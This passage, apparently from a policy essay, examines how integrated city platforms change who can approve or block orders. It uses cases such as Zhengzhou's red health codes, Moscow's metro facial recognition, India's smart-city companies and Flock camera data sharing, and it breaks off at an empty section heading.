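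Adding staff can make an order harder to block. If the city trains four operators and any two can carry out the order, no single operator can block it, and the chance that at least two comply is about 97 per cent. An ordinary shift rota could have this effect without anyone intending it.

People can also report an order they carry out. If each person who receives it has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one person does is about 72 per cent with the 12 officials and 19 per cent with the two operators.

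These obstacles also hinder good orders, which is why defenders of integration want fewer of them. Ideally, many people would have to agree before a city cut off a protest, and very few before it dealt with a gas leak, but the commands to the equipment might be identical in both cases.

### From front-line officials to system designers

The standing permissions in the example mean that somebody agreed to the action before anyone ordered it. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how this happened in two large Dutch agencies. Discretion is the freedom an official has in applying a general rule to a particular case. As the agencies automated their work, it moved from the officials who dealt with the public to the people who designed the computer systems.

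Speeding fines are the clearer case. Before 1990, a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could give a warning instead of a ticket. If the driver got a ticket and didn't pay, a public prosecutor reviewed the case and could lower the fine or drop the matter before it went to a judge. Three people in separate institutions could each let the driver off. Under the system introduced in 1990, a camera photographs the number plate, police clerks enter the data, and a central agency's computer sends out the fine. An official considers the circumstances only if the driver appeals, which few do.

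Software and a legal change together removed these decisions. The Netherlands moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law at the same time, so that a fine no longer required a judge. Hangzhou also combined its technical change with a legal one, its data-sharing ordinance.

Student grants changed more gradually. Officials once had enormous leeway and sometimes used it badly. They could give a girl less than a boy, for example, because she could sew her own clothes. By the early 1980s they could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal. They were still formally responsible for each decision, but Bovens and Zouridis write that in practice they "merely pressed a button". Under a new law in 1986, the computer made the decision and staff typed in the forms. Counting signatures in the early 1980s would have missed most of this change, because the officials were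 still there.

The designers of such systems have to decide what vague terms in the law mean, and their choices apply to everyone. In the student grants system, an administrative court later rejected the way they had turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm. A court could therefore still block the designers, but only after the system had already applied their interpretation.

I think the main difference for a city is timing. A water engineer who receives an order to cut off a district knows which district it is and can probably guess why. The people who set up the standing permission, perhaps two years earlier with floods in mind, couldn't know which district would be cut off or why. They had a real chance to refuse, but only before there was anything to object to. They also can't report an improper order they never see.

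Bovens and Zouridis limit their claim to large agencies that handle thousands of similar cases under detailed rules, and they leave open whether it extends to work such as policing. Their description fits parking fines and relief payments well, but not closing a district's roads during a protest, which is rare and depends on judgement. But they expect automation to lead to more automation, since automating some of an organisation's work creates pressure to centralise and standardise the rest.

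Later work is divided. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) extended the diagnosis to organisations that use data science to plan their resources and interventions. Rossi, Tuurnas and Stenvall (2024), in *Street-level bureaucrats as policymakers in the implementation of information system*, treat front-line social services staff as still making policy while their employer introduces new software. Both papers could be right if staff have most influence while a system is new and its managers need their help.

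AI agents could extend the Dutch pattern to less routine work. Roland Berger describes AI city governance as a shortened chain in which data reaches the right person, a model assesses the situation, an agent acts and the results feed back automatically. Nobody has to agree before the agent acts on the model's assessment, except in the high-risk uses that the firm would reserve for people.

### India's smart-city companies

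A city can also reduce the number of people who have to agree by changing its institutions, and India tried this. In June 2015 the central government launched the Smart Cities Mission, which eventually covered 100 cities. Each city had to set up a company, called a special purpose vehicle, to plan and run its projects. The city and state governments own equal shares in each company, and they and the central government have seats on its board.

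*Smart Cities Mission* (2024), a report by the Indian parliament's Standing Committee on Housing and Urban Affairs, records that all 100 cities in the mission had opened command centres. The housing ministry told the committee that the board of each city's company would decide who manages and controls the centre, and would settle disputes over jurisdiction. That would give a company board a lot of authority over a room that the police, the water supplier and the traffic department all use.

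The central government's guidelines encouraged states and cities to go further. *Implementation of Projects and Monitoring*, part of a 2025 audit of the southern state of Karnataka by India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), lists the main steps. The company would take over the municipal council's rights and obligations for the smart-city project. Its chief executive would receive the city government's decision-making powers, and its board would receive the approval powers of the state's municipal department. CAG's audit of the eastern state of Odisha describes the companies as outside the city governments' purview, to give the companies more autonomy in making decisions.

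On paper, then, a project that used to need approval from the council, the city's officials and a state department might now need only the company's. Members of the parliamentary committee told the ministry that the companies were diluting the power of city governments. The ministry replied that the companies complemented city governments, and that the structure had allowed "quicker and efficient decision making". These answers don't really conflict with the complaint, because requiring fewer people to agree is one way to speed up decisions.

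In Karnataka, however, it mostly didn't happen. CAG found that the founding documents of the state's seven companies allowed only Bengaluru's to approve projects. The documents required the other six "to get approval". A state steering committee kept the power to approve tenders and changes to projects, and a technical committee also had to agree to changes. In December 2022 the state let the companies approve changes and extensions, but it took that power back in July 2023. The companies awarded only 45 of their 645 projects on time. The state blamed consultants and slow preparation, so the extra approvals are at most part of the reason.

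For most of Karnataka's companies, the reform had therefore added a body to the process without removing the state's veto. The effect on the elected council is less clear, since it could lose its say to the company even while the state kept its veto.

City councils may not have had much power to lose. Hindustan Times' *The city that shines only when VIPs come visiting* (2026) reports that an audit of 393 city governments in 18 states found they effectively controlled only four of the 18 functions assigned to them. This seriously weakens the claim that the companies took power from elected councils, because a council can't lose a veto it never had in practice. Business Standard's *Cities cannot be run from state capitals, says NITI Aayog's Rajiv Gauba* (2026) reports that Gauba, a member of NITI Aayog, argues that state capitals cannot run cities and wants directly elected mayors. That change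 would probably spread power between states and cities, but it might concentrate power within a city, because a directly elected mayor depends less on councillors.

The companies did reduce independence in some places by giving one person two jobs. In Karnataka, CAG warned of a conflict of interest when the head of a city's administration also ran its company. CAG's *Governance Framework*, a chapter of a 2025 audit of the northern city of Dehradun, reports that the district magistrate, a state-appointed official whose duties include public order, always served as the company's chief executive as well. If a decision needs both office-holders to sign, one person can then provide both signatures. Six people held the double post in seven spells between August 2017 and September 2024, one of which lasted less than three months. That turnover would have made it hard for any of them to build up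 personal control, but it was no obstacle to control by the state government that appointed them.

The bodies meant to oversee the companies rarely met. Each city was supposed to have an advisory forum that included members of parliament, the mayor and residents' representatives. The Standing Committee on Housing and Urban Affairs counted 778 meetings across the 100 cities up to September 2023, or about one a year in each city. Most cities had held between one and eight, and Amaravati and Imphal had held none. In two cities in the northern state of Haryana, municipal monitoring committees held 10 of 133 scheduled meetings, according to NewsDrum's *Over 60 per cent smart city projects delayed in Faridabad, Karnal*. These bodies could not have blocked much, but their members could have asked questions and complained in public. In Chennai, for example, they could have asked why the company dropped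 eight planned projects worth 2.8 billion rupees. Auditors found that it had no valid justification, according to DT Next's *Fund diversion, scrapped tech projects in Smart City Mission*.

City departments, by contrast, still had a good deal of power to block action. In the twin cities of Hubballi-Dharwad in Karnataka, the police had not connected their surveillance system to the command centre despite several letters asking them to. The bus operator withheld the locations of its cameras. The state government told CAG that some departments' systems weren't ready and that other departments were unwilling to share for security reasons. In Dehradun, the electricity department left its poles in the way of a new drain, although every important department had a seat on the state's steering committee.

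Front-line workers kept some influence too. Belagavi, another city in Karnataka, trained its sanitation workers to scan electronic tags on houses so that managers could see where workers had missed a collection. In May 2024 the scans covered between 55 and 72 per cent of the tagged houses. CAG doesn't explain the gap, and broken scanners are as plausible a cause as reluctant workers. Either way, managers couldn't tell from the scans whether workers had collected waste from the remaining houses.

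A department that refuses to connect its cameras is protecting its own control of them, which may or may not help residents. Refusing is easiest before the systems are joined. After that, a police chief who objects to a particular use has to disconnect something that other agencies rely on, which is much harder to justify.

The Indian evidence only weakly supports the third premise. The central government tried to reduce the number of bodies that had to agree, but states and departments kept their vetoes. But nearly all of this evidence concerns building projects and data, so it is little help in judging who could stop an operator from closing a road. It also lacks a comparison with similar cities outside the mission.

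The arrangement may change. Central funding ended in March 2025, and Hindustan Times' *Smart City Mission funds likely to run out by September* (2026) reported in July that the command centres were under severe strain. The parliamentary committee had recommended connecting each state's centres to a single state-level one. If the state centre only received data, $k$ and $b$ for local actions would stay the same. If it could also send commands, it would open a second route to the same equipment, and $k$ depends on the route that needs the fewest people.

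### Witnesses, logs and second approvals

Defenders of integration can object that even if a platform removes people who had to agree to an order, it adds people who can see it. In a command centre, staff from many agencies can see an order that once passed between two people on the telephone.

Suppose the two operators in the invented example work in a room with 16 desks, each staffed by a different agency. If everyone in the room sees the order and has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 85 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the original 12 officials. But the staff at the other desks have to be able to see what the operators are doing, and they need someone independent to tell. They also can't stop a power cut that takes three seconds. Witnesses make it more likely that the mayor will answer for the order later, which might deter a mayor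 who faces an election but do very little otherwise.

Logs can't stop anything either, and someone independent has to read them too. In Dehradun, for example, CAG repeatedly asked the company for basic records of how it had prepared the city's proposal, including its consultation with residents. The state government promised them in June 2024, but they hadn't arrived by October. The auditors also found payments without proper authorisation and reimbursements without supporting documents. These were ordinary office records. A platform that logs commands automatically should do better, but the company would still have to hand over the logs.

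Required second approvals are the most promising of the three, because they can stop an action before it happens. The city in the example could program its console to cut the power only after someone from each of the four agencies approves. If the four decide independently, the chance of compliance falls from 64 per cent to 41 per cent, and they could still respond to a real emergency in under a minute. Software can keep several vetoes and remove most of the delay, while neither the old agencies nor the two-operator console did both. I think this shows that a city can join services together without reducing the number of people who have to agree.

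Requiring several approvals works only if the requirement is hard to change. If one administrator can reduce the number of approvals from four to none and then send the command, $k$ is one, even if the screen shows a higher number. The approvers must also be willing to refuse. Bovens and Zouridis cite research on Dutch agencies in which officials made most of their errors when a computer gave them incomplete support, because they relied on it too heavily. Fully automated support produced better legal decisions. Approvers might also rely too heavily on the console.

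Bovens and Zouridis suggest supervising the design itself. Parliament or the national audit office would review how officials had translated the law into software, and the public could read the decision trees online. For a city platform, the equivalent would be to publish which actions need approval, who must give it, and who can change those requirements, leaving out details that would help an intruder. A city could also test whether its second approvers catch bad orders by occasionally sending them a simulated order that they ought to refuse and counting how many refuse it.

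## When city systems have been used as leverage over residents

In Zhengzhou in June 2022, two officials told three people to turn the Covid health codes of certain bank customers red, which barred the customers from trains, buses and public buildings. The three should have refused, but they carried out the order. None of the customers was known to have Covid, but many were planning to protest.

### Zhengzhou's red codes

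In April 2022, four small rural banks in Henan closed their online services, citing a system upgrade, and thousands of depositors across China lost access to their savings. Thornton, in *Grid Meets Web*, dates the first protest, outside the banking regulator's office in Zhengzhou, to late May.

A health code was a QR code in a phone app, tied to the user's national identity number. A green code let the user move freely, yellow meant a week of isolation, and red meant two weeks of quarantine. The app's algorithm combined the user's own answers with records from public transport, phone masts and scans at building entrances, and local government departments added their own data. Thornton stresses that local governments could also change the rules that produced the colours. A code therefore looked like a medical finding even when an official had chosen the colour.

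Depositors told Luo (2022) that they had left home with green codes, which turned red when they scanned in at Zhengzhou's main railway station. The city's disciplinary authorities opened an investigation on 17 June and announced their findings five days later. According to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, the decision to turn the codes red came from Feng Xianbin, who ran the social governance department of the city's epidemic command centre, and his deputy, Zhang Linlin. They passed it to two officials responsible for social stability and health codes, and to a deputy manager at the city's big-data company.

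The investigators counted 1,317 depositors with red codes. Of these, 446 had scanned a code after arriving in Henan, and 871 were outside the province. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* explains that people could scan Zhengzhou's code from home, and some who were planning the trip did.

Five people were thus enough to restrict 1,317, and there is no sign that any of the five objected or told a journalist. Feng worked in epidemic control and was also a deputy head of the party commission that oversees the city's police and courts, so the same official had a reason to prevent a protest and authority over a medical tool that could prevent it. If a doctor had held the epidemic post, Feng would at least have had to persuade the doctor.

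It is less clear how much the abuse depended on joined-up systems. Somebody had to match a list of bank customers to the health-code database, and Sixth Tone notes that the investigators did not explain how the officials got the customers' details. They could have come through a permanent link between the banks and the city, but a spreadsheet from a bank or a regulator would have been enough. The health code itself needed pooled data, because a red code worked only if stations, shops and neighbourhood staff all checked the same record. Without that shared record, police could still have waited at the station with a list of names, but dealing with the 871 people elsewhere would have been much harder because it would have required the cooperation of police in many other cities.

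The targeting was also less precise than it looks. One depositor told Sixth Tone that the codes of four relatives under the same household registration had turned red along with hers. Another, in Qingdao, scanned the Zhengzhou code on 11 June and got a red result. A week later her Qingdao code turned red too, although she had not left home. Thornton describes China's local codes as persistently incompatible, with some people needing six of them, but this incompatibility evidently did not protect the Qingdao depositor.

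### Punishment and a second round

The case became public because depositors complained online and journalists reported it. The authorities dismissed Feng, demoted Zhang and gave the other three demerits. *Authorities adamant that health codes must be used for COVID prevention only* (Zhang, 2022) reported that a national health official restated the rule two days later. Chen Zhi, a Shanghai lawyer, told Sixth Tone that these were internal party punishments, which left open whether anyone would be held legally responsible for the breach of privacy.

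On 8 July, after the punishments, nine depositors from different provinces said their codes had turned red again, Sixth Tone reported in *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). One depositor said about 400 had planned to arrive in Zhengzhou that day. The codes turned green within minutes of people calling the city's hotline. The city's data bureau blamed "technical issues" during an upgrade the night before and said it had fixed them by 8 a.m.

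That explanation could be true, but only someone with access to the logs could check it. When a system can fail by accident, officials can cause a failure deliberately and call it an accident.

The red codes only partly prevented protest. Thornton records that several thousand depositors gathered outside the Zhengzhou branch of the central bank about five weeks after the first protest, and that police and men in white shirts beat many of them.

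The career penalties were temporary, at least for Zhang. Caixin's *Career Rehabilitation of Punished Chinese Officials Raises Eyebrows* (2024) reports that two years after her demotion she was party secretary of the city's culture, broadcasting and tourism bureau. An official given a similar order now might reasonably conclude that obeying it carries a modest risk.

### What became of the codes

When China dropped its zero-Covid policy in December 2022, the codes lost their medical purpose. A 2021 document from the State Council, China's cabinet, had said that cities should destroy them or "properly handle" them once the pandemic ended, and should not use the data for anything else. South China Morning Post's *What does China plan to do with mountain of personal health code* reports that local governments interpreted this differently. Beijing and Guizhou merged their codes into general government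 apps, while Shanghai kept its code, saying it had other uses in running the city. The three big phone carriers shut down their separate travel-tracking card and erased its data.

Guangdong announced in February 2023 that it had deleted its data. But Caixin's *Disable China's 'Health Codes' as Soon as Possible* (2023) reports that the province had closed only some of the services attached to its health code, such as health declarations, while the code itself kept running. Wuxi, a city in Jiangsu, went further, and few other places followed its example. Sixth Tone's *Citing Privacy, Wuxi Deletes 1 Billion Pieces of COVID-19 Data* reports that the city shut 40 apps as well as deleting data, and Thornton adds that it invited an outside auditor and a notary to watch the deletion.

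Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, told the South China Morning Post that the law gave local governments no basis for keeping the data, but that its enforcement provisions lacked "real teeth". An anonymous person close to one provincial capital's data system said that the records were better than anything collected before and would probably go into a police database. This is only one source's prediction, but a data bureau would have an obvious reason to keep its most complete record yet of residents' movements.

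Thornton's main example of reuse is a residence code that Guangdong's police introduced in September 2022. It links a person's identity number to their address, and people scan it to enter libraries, museums and hospitals. She warns that officials could use it to exclude anyone they consider objectionable. She gives no example of this happening, and most users presumably find the code convenient.

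Public anger has stopped at least one extension of a city platform. In September 2020 Suzhou tried out a "civilisation code" inside its health app, which was to score residents on things like traffic behaviour and volunteering and give high scorers priority in public services. The city withdrew it after three days of criticism online. Even without competitive elections, residents could block a new use of a platform if the city announced it first, but the depositors in Zhengzhou had no warning.

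### Moscow's metro

Moscow attached facial recognition to a transport system that most residents can't easily avoid. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the city connected just over 3,000 cameras to live facial recognition in September 2017 and had connected all of its roughly 175,000 by September 2020. Federal rules on transport security gave the police and the Federal Security Service access to the metro's data.

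Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police who monitor the internet for extremism found photographs of him on the messaging service Telegram, identified him, and arrested him in a station a week later. He said the officers told him that the cameras had recognised him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles (about 283 euros) for not notifying the city in advance, which was required because the figure counted as an object that could be quickly assembled.

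The European Court of Human Rights ruled in July 2023 that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. The Russian government had stopped answering the court's letters more than a year earlier, so the ruling probably changed little in Moscow. It also leaves other governments some room to use facial recognition. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, reads it as requiring detailed rules and safeguards, not a ban.

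Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech* draws on a review of more than 2,000 court cases and reports that cameras played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, most of them in 2021. The footage usually came from the city's information technology department, according to a Reuters graphic on the same cases. Defendants appealed 153 of the guilty verdicts and lost about 90 per cent of the appeals.

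After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the police began detaining people before they could protest. Cameras in the metro photograph passengers at the gates, and software called Sfera compares each face with a database. If it finds someone on a list, officers in the station respond within seconds or minutes. OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors repression, counted at least 141 such detentions in 2022. According to Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022*, 37 of them were on Victory Day in May and 43 on Russia Day in June, so more than half happened on two public holidays.

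Reuters interviewed 29 of the people police had stopped. Officers had held them for between ten minutes and 18 hours and charged none of them. At least 12 had to sign a paper before leaving, either promising not to protest or acknowledging a warning. In May, police stopped Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee who had once stood alone in a square with an anti-war poster, as he was going to a protest. They detained him again on his way home the same day, and again in June, August and September. An official advised him to stay away from demonstrations because he had a young child.

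This is leverage because Chernyshov risked losing a day each time he rode the metro, even though nobody barred him from it.

The officers making the arrest may know very little about it. The International Press Institute (IPI) describes how police stopped a journalist named Ivanov as soon as he entered the metro. The officers knew only that Sfera had flagged him, not why they were holding him. His outlet later worked out that the system's picture of him came from the outlet's Telegram post about his release from an earlier detention. An officer who doesn't know the reason for an arrest can hardly object if it is improper, and standing permissions create the same problem for a water engineer.

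By the end of 2022, OVD-Info had helped detainees file 18 lawsuits asking courts to declare the use of Sfera and the resulting detentions unlawful. Human Rights Watch (2022) found that Russian law did not meaningfully restrict facial recognition, so the courts have few limits to enforce.

In October 2022, police also used the system to look for men avoiding the draft. Human Rights Watch mentions an activist, Yulia Zhivtsova, whom the system mistakenly flagged as a draftee. Mistakes like this are to be expected when a system scans so many people. If the gates scanned 5 million faces a day and the software wrongly matched one in a million, police would stop five people by mistake every day.

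The search for conscripts continued in 2025. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Camera shy* (2025) quoted a lawyer who said that young men were most at risk of illegal detention while using the metro. That autumn, The Insider reported on a 19-year-old who was challenging his draft order. His legal advisers had told him to avoid the metro, but he went to a station to meet his girlfriend and police detained him immediately. Radio Azattyk's *В МВД России отчитались о задержании в московском метро 140 мигрантов* reported that police detained about 140 migrants in the metro in late August 2026, in a raid that the interior ministry credited to the "newest technology". The newspaper Argumenty Nedeli identified the technology as facial recognition.

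Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, defends the cameras as crime prevention. In August 2026 he said that facial recognition had caught more than 30,000 criminals and that car thefts, robberies and burglaries had fallen to a small fraction of their former level, according to Vesti's *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц*. Vesti is a state outlet, Sobyanin was leading his party's election list, and he gave most of the credit to the police. But even if many of the 30,000 cases are weak, the system is almost certainly used far more against ordinary crime than against protest. That makes it harder to give up, but doesn't limit its use against protesters.

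Protest has meanwhile become rarer. OVD-Info's *Repression in Russia in 2025* (2026) reports that arrests at protests fell to a third of their 2024 level, while prison sentences in political cases grew longer. Facial recognition may have contributed by making people expect to be caught. The long sentences and the departure of many former protesters may also have contributed, and nobody has separated these effects.

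### Xinjiang and Iran

Xinjiang's police platform, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, combines many more kinds of data than Moscow's. Xinjiang is a region of western China where the government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Human Rights Watch worked with a security firm to take apart a phone app that officials there used to communicate with the platform, to see what tasks they were given, and published its analysis in 2019. The platform combined records from checkpoints, phones, vehicles and identity cards with details that officials typed in during home visits. When it flagged someone, an official received instructions through the app to investigate and report back.

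One of the triggers was unusual household electricity use, which the app could prompt an official to investigate. This is the kind of function creep that Cugurullo warned of, though the platform used the meter reading only as a clue, and the analysis does not show it cutting off anyone's power.

The app's code shows what officials had to collect but not how often an alert led to a detention. Later in 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked documents from the region that give some of this information. According to one of them, the platform produced 24,412 names of suspicious people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64 per cent, to what the government called education and training, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. A human investigator was supposed to check each name, but if investigators confirmed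 almost two thirds of such a long list in a week, they can't have examined each case very closely.

Governments have rounded up whole populations using paper registers, so detention on this scale did not require a platform. The platform probably mattered more for choosing whom to detain and for finding reasons to suspect people who had done nothing illegal.

Iran needed much less integration to enforce its dress rules. In April 2023 the police announced that they would use cameras to identify women who did not cover their hair. On the roads, a camera photographed the car, the police looked up the number plate, and the owner got a text message. This works much like the Dutch system for speeding fines, and any country that automates traffic fines already links cameras to car owners in the same way.

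According to a police spokesman's figures, published by Amnesty International, in the first two months the police sent almost a million warnings, issued more than 133,000 orders to take a car off the road for a set period, and impounded 2,000 cars. That is about one impounded car for every 500 warnings, so enforcement relied mostly on the threat. The penalty fell on the car's owner, which gave a taxi driver or a father a reason to police what his passengers wore. Reports came from people as well as cameras. In 2025 a United Nations fact-finding mission described an app called Nazer, through which police and approved members of the public could report a car.

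### Los Angeles and Singapore

The clearest case of a city using utilities as leverage happened in a democracy and involved no AI. In August 2020, Los Angeles mayor Eric Garcetti authorised the city to cut off water and power at houses where large parties repeatedly broke its pandemic rules. The police would confirm a repeat violation and give notice, then ask the Department of Water and Power to disconnect the property within 48 hours. Two weeks after the announcement, the city cut power to a Hollywood Hills house rented by a group of social media stars.

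Los Angeles could do this because the city owns its utility. A mayor whose residents buy electricity from a private company would have had to persuade the company or go to court. Owning the utility therefore gave the city the kind of leverage that people fear a shared platform might provide, and the city needed only a written request to use it. A platform might have cut the 48 hours to a few seconds, leaving almost no time for anyone to object.

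Garcetti's policy differed from Zhengzhou's in that he announced it in public, it targeted conduct that the rules already banned, and residents could vote against him or sue. But withdrawing necessities such as water and power punishes everyone in the house, whether or not they organised the party.

Singapore's case involved the reuse of data rather than leverage. Ministers had assured residents that the government would use records from TraceTogether, its contact-tracing app, only to trace infections. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the records under ordinary criminal procedure law, and it emerged that they had already done so in a murder investigation. San Diego's police similarly used footage from streetlights that the city had bought to study traffic.

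The next month, Parliament passed a law limiting police use of the data to seven kinds of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. The response was quick and much clearer than anything China's provinces did with their health codes. But the law also made lawful a use of the data that ministers had promised would not happen, and some people had joined because of that promise.

### An older kind of leverage

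Chinese officials were cutting off households' utilities to pressure them long before cities had integrated AI control platforms. China's Administrative Coercion Law, which took effect in January 2012, forbids government bodies to stop residents' water, electricity, heating or gas to force them to comply with an administrative decision. Before the law, local governments and developers had been using such cuts to drive people out of homes that stood in the way of new construction.

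The ban applies even when an official closes a valve through a platform. But with a platform, nobody has to go to the building, so one fewer person can refuse. The ban also covers only household utilities, so it would not have helped the depositors in Zhengzhou, because officials there restricted their movement instead.

On this point, China's written law is stricter than the policy Los Angeles adopted. But Chinese officials may not always obey it, and the ban is of little use to a household without an independent court to enforce it.

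### How much the cases prove

| Case | What was joined | Who gave the order | Who was affected | What followed | Did it need joined systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhengzhou, 2022 | Health codes and a list of bank customers | Two city officials | 1,317 depositors | Party punishments; one official later returned to a senior post | Yes for people outside Henan, probably not at the station |
| Moscow, since 2019 | Cameras, metro gates and police lists | Police; who chose the names is unclear | Hundreds of protesters, then draftees and migrants | Most appeals failed; use widened | Yes, for finding people as they travelled |
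| Xinjiang, 2017 | Checkpoints, phones, vehicles, home visits and electricity use | Regional authorities | 24,412 people flagged in one week | Mass detention | Not for detention, probably for choosing whom to detain |
| Iran, 2023 | Road cameras, vehicle register and phone numbers | Police | Owners of cars, in almost a million warnings | 2,000 cars impounded in two months | Yes, but only what traffic fines already use |
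| Los Angeles, 2020 | Nothing beyond common ownership | Mayor | Houses holding banned parties | City cut the power to at least one house | No |
| Singapore, 2021 | Contact-tracing records and police inquiries | Police | App users in criminal inquiries | A law limiting police use | Only a legal power to demand the data |

These cases can't show how often cities misuse their systems, because they are the ones that became known. Hundreds of Chinese cities ran health codes, and nobody has counted how many used them against troublesome residents. It would be wrong to assume that all of them did, or that Zhengzhou was the only one.

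The missing cases are probably also harder to detect than the known ones. A depositor whose health code turns red without an infection knows that something is wrong, and 1,317 people with the same bank can find out that it happened to the others too. But a household whose water stops for a day will usually assume that a pipe has burst. A city that used its utilities against a few residents at a time and called each cut a fault might never appear in a list like this.

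Most of the known abuses rest on identifying people and restricting their movement. The platform in Xinjiang drew on a utility's data, and Los Angeles cut off a utility's service, but in none of the six cases did officials use a shared AI platform to shut off several services. This is partly because few cities seem to have that power yet, as the deployments in Hangzhou, Rio and elsewhere suggest. Restricting movement is also more convenient. Zhengzhou could not have cut off water to 871 people who lived in other provinces, but it could keep them from travelling.

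Keeping utilities off a city's platform may do little to prevent abuse, because these cases required few connections between systems. Officials in Zhengzhou needed only one database and one list, and the police in Iran needed only what a traffic department already has. A federated design might not have stopped either, since agencies in such a design still answer each other's requests. It would have helped in Zhengzhou only if someone outside Feng's chain of command could have refused the request, or at least questioned how 1,317 bank customers were connected to an epidemic.

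## Who ends up in control: city, national government, supplier or intruder

In Zhengzhou, the order to turn the health codes red came from inside the city government. But a platform can also serve the national government, the company that supplies it, or somebody who breaks into it. Whether any of them gains power at the city's expense depends on what they can do without anyone else's consent.

### Mayors and Beijing

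China's national government outranks every mayor, but it has long relied on local officials for information about their cities, and those officials often have reasons to withhold it. Pan and Chen (2018) found in *Concealing Corruption* that a Chinese monitoring agency systematically left residents' online complaints of corruption out of its internal reports to higher officials when the complaints implicated lower-ranking officials or their associates.

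Sensors that report automatically get around officials who would misreport the data. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied what happened when Chinese cities automated their air-pollution monitoring. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of dust in the air, immediately rose by 35 per cent. The cities switched on different days, so the weather is an unlikely explanation. If the new readings were accurate, the old ones had shown only about 74 per cent ($1/1.35$) of the real pollution. Officials can still tamper with the sensors. In Xi'an, some stuffed cotton into the air samplers, and a court jailed them in 2017.

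This result is strong but narrow, because it concerns one number that Beijing badly wanted. For a whole city brain, much depends on whether Beijing receives the raw data or the city's summary of it. The Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development and the eight other bodies behind the November 2026 opinion seem to want something close to raw data. They plan a national database of buildings and municipal facilities and want to integrate it closely with cities' sensor systems.

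Cities would still run the platforms under this plan. Nothing in it lets a ministry operate a city's pumps or traffic lights. The ministries would make the rules, assess the results and tighten the approval of smart-city projects. They also tell local governments to include the results of valuable AI uses in official evaluations, which gives ambitious mayors a good reason to build what Beijing wants.

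A Chinese mayor can gain power over city departments while losing some to the national government. In Hangzhou, the mayor could already criticise department heads who uploaded too little data. If that data then goes to a national database, both the mayor and national ministries can see information that departments used to keep private.

Chinese cities have kept a fair amount of freedom in how they use their systems. After the pandemic, Wuxi deleted its health-code data while Shanghai kept its code running, both under the same State Council instructions. The officials in Zhengzhou acted first and faced punishment later. Beijing can see more than it used to and can punish a mayor, but the evidence doesn't show it running city platforms day to day.

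### Federal agents and other cities' police

American city police don't take orders from the federal government, so federal agents normally need their cooperation to use police cameras. In 2025, federal agents searched many of these cameras through a network run by the company Flock Safety, without the local police realising it.

Flock's system only tracks cars, so it isn't an integrated city platform, but it is relevant here because it connects thousands of places. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a report from the University of Washington's human rights centre (UWCHR), describes how it works. Roadside cameras photograph every passing car, AI converts the pictures into text, and Flock stores the text in a central database. Officers can then search for a number plate or for features such as a roof rack or bumper sticker. Each police department chooses whether to share its data with nobody,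 with named agencies, across its state or nationwide, and can turn on a feature called National Lookup by ticking a single box.

UWCHR asked 48 law enforcement agencies in Washington state for their records and received them from 35 jurisdictions. At least eight agencies had deliberately shared their cameras with the US Border Patrol at some point in 2025. The Border Patrol had also searched the cameras of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly agreed to this. In other cases a local officer ran the search as a favour. On 23 May 2025, for example, a user at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office made two searches across 89 networks and gave the reason as "ICE", the federal agency that carries out deportations.

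404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* reports that Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras across the country, and that one police department didn't know it was sharing with the agency. Flock then paused its federal pilot programmes. Flock Safety's *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025) complained of "mischaracterizations and factual errors" in UWCHR's report and said that the researchers had never contacted the company.

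UWCHR could not establish whether the ten departments had ticked the National Lookup box without understanding it or whether Flock had given the Border Patrol access some other way. The difference matters more for deciding who is to blame than for deciding who was in control, because in both cases a police chief who had never agreed to the searches had no chance to refuse them.

Explicit prohibitions failed too. In Mountain View, California, the police chief had designed the programme to bar out-of-state sharing and access for immigration enforcement. Lee (2026) reports in *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* that an audit found the system had enforced neither rule. Illinois has a law against using plate data for immigration enforcement, yet *Reason* reports that one Illinois police department's records contained more than 4,000 immigration-related searches by police around the country in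 less than a year.

Most of the officers who gained access to other cities' cameras were probably local police rather than federal agents. In Pflugerville, Texas, a resident discovered that 459 outside agencies had searched the city's cameras 1.6 million times (Petrovich, 2026, *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface*). In May 2025, a user at a Texas sheriff's office searched cameras in Prosser, Washington, and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". Washington protects abortion by law and Texas bans nearly all abortions, so Prosser's cameras were helping to enforce a policy that its own state rejects.

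One willing officer at any agency is enough for a network like this to be misused. If each of the 459 agencies had a 1 per cent chance in a given year of employing somebody who misuses the cameras, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would employ such a person is $1 - 0.99^{459} \approx 99$ per cent. In Lufkin, Texas, a grand jury indicted a police officer on 100 felony charges over misuse of Flock data, according to the governor's office.

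Flock's cameras commonly compare each plate with lists from a national FBI database, without anyone running a search. *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, reports that one of these lists targets immigrants on behalf of ICE. A city that checked only its search records could easily miss this.

The public knows about most of these searches because Flock's software logged them, which supports the builders' case for audit trails. But the city of Sedro-Woolley refused UWCHR's request, saying no records existed because it had never run the reports. Officers can also type "investigation" as the reason for almost any search.

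### What a supplier can do without the city

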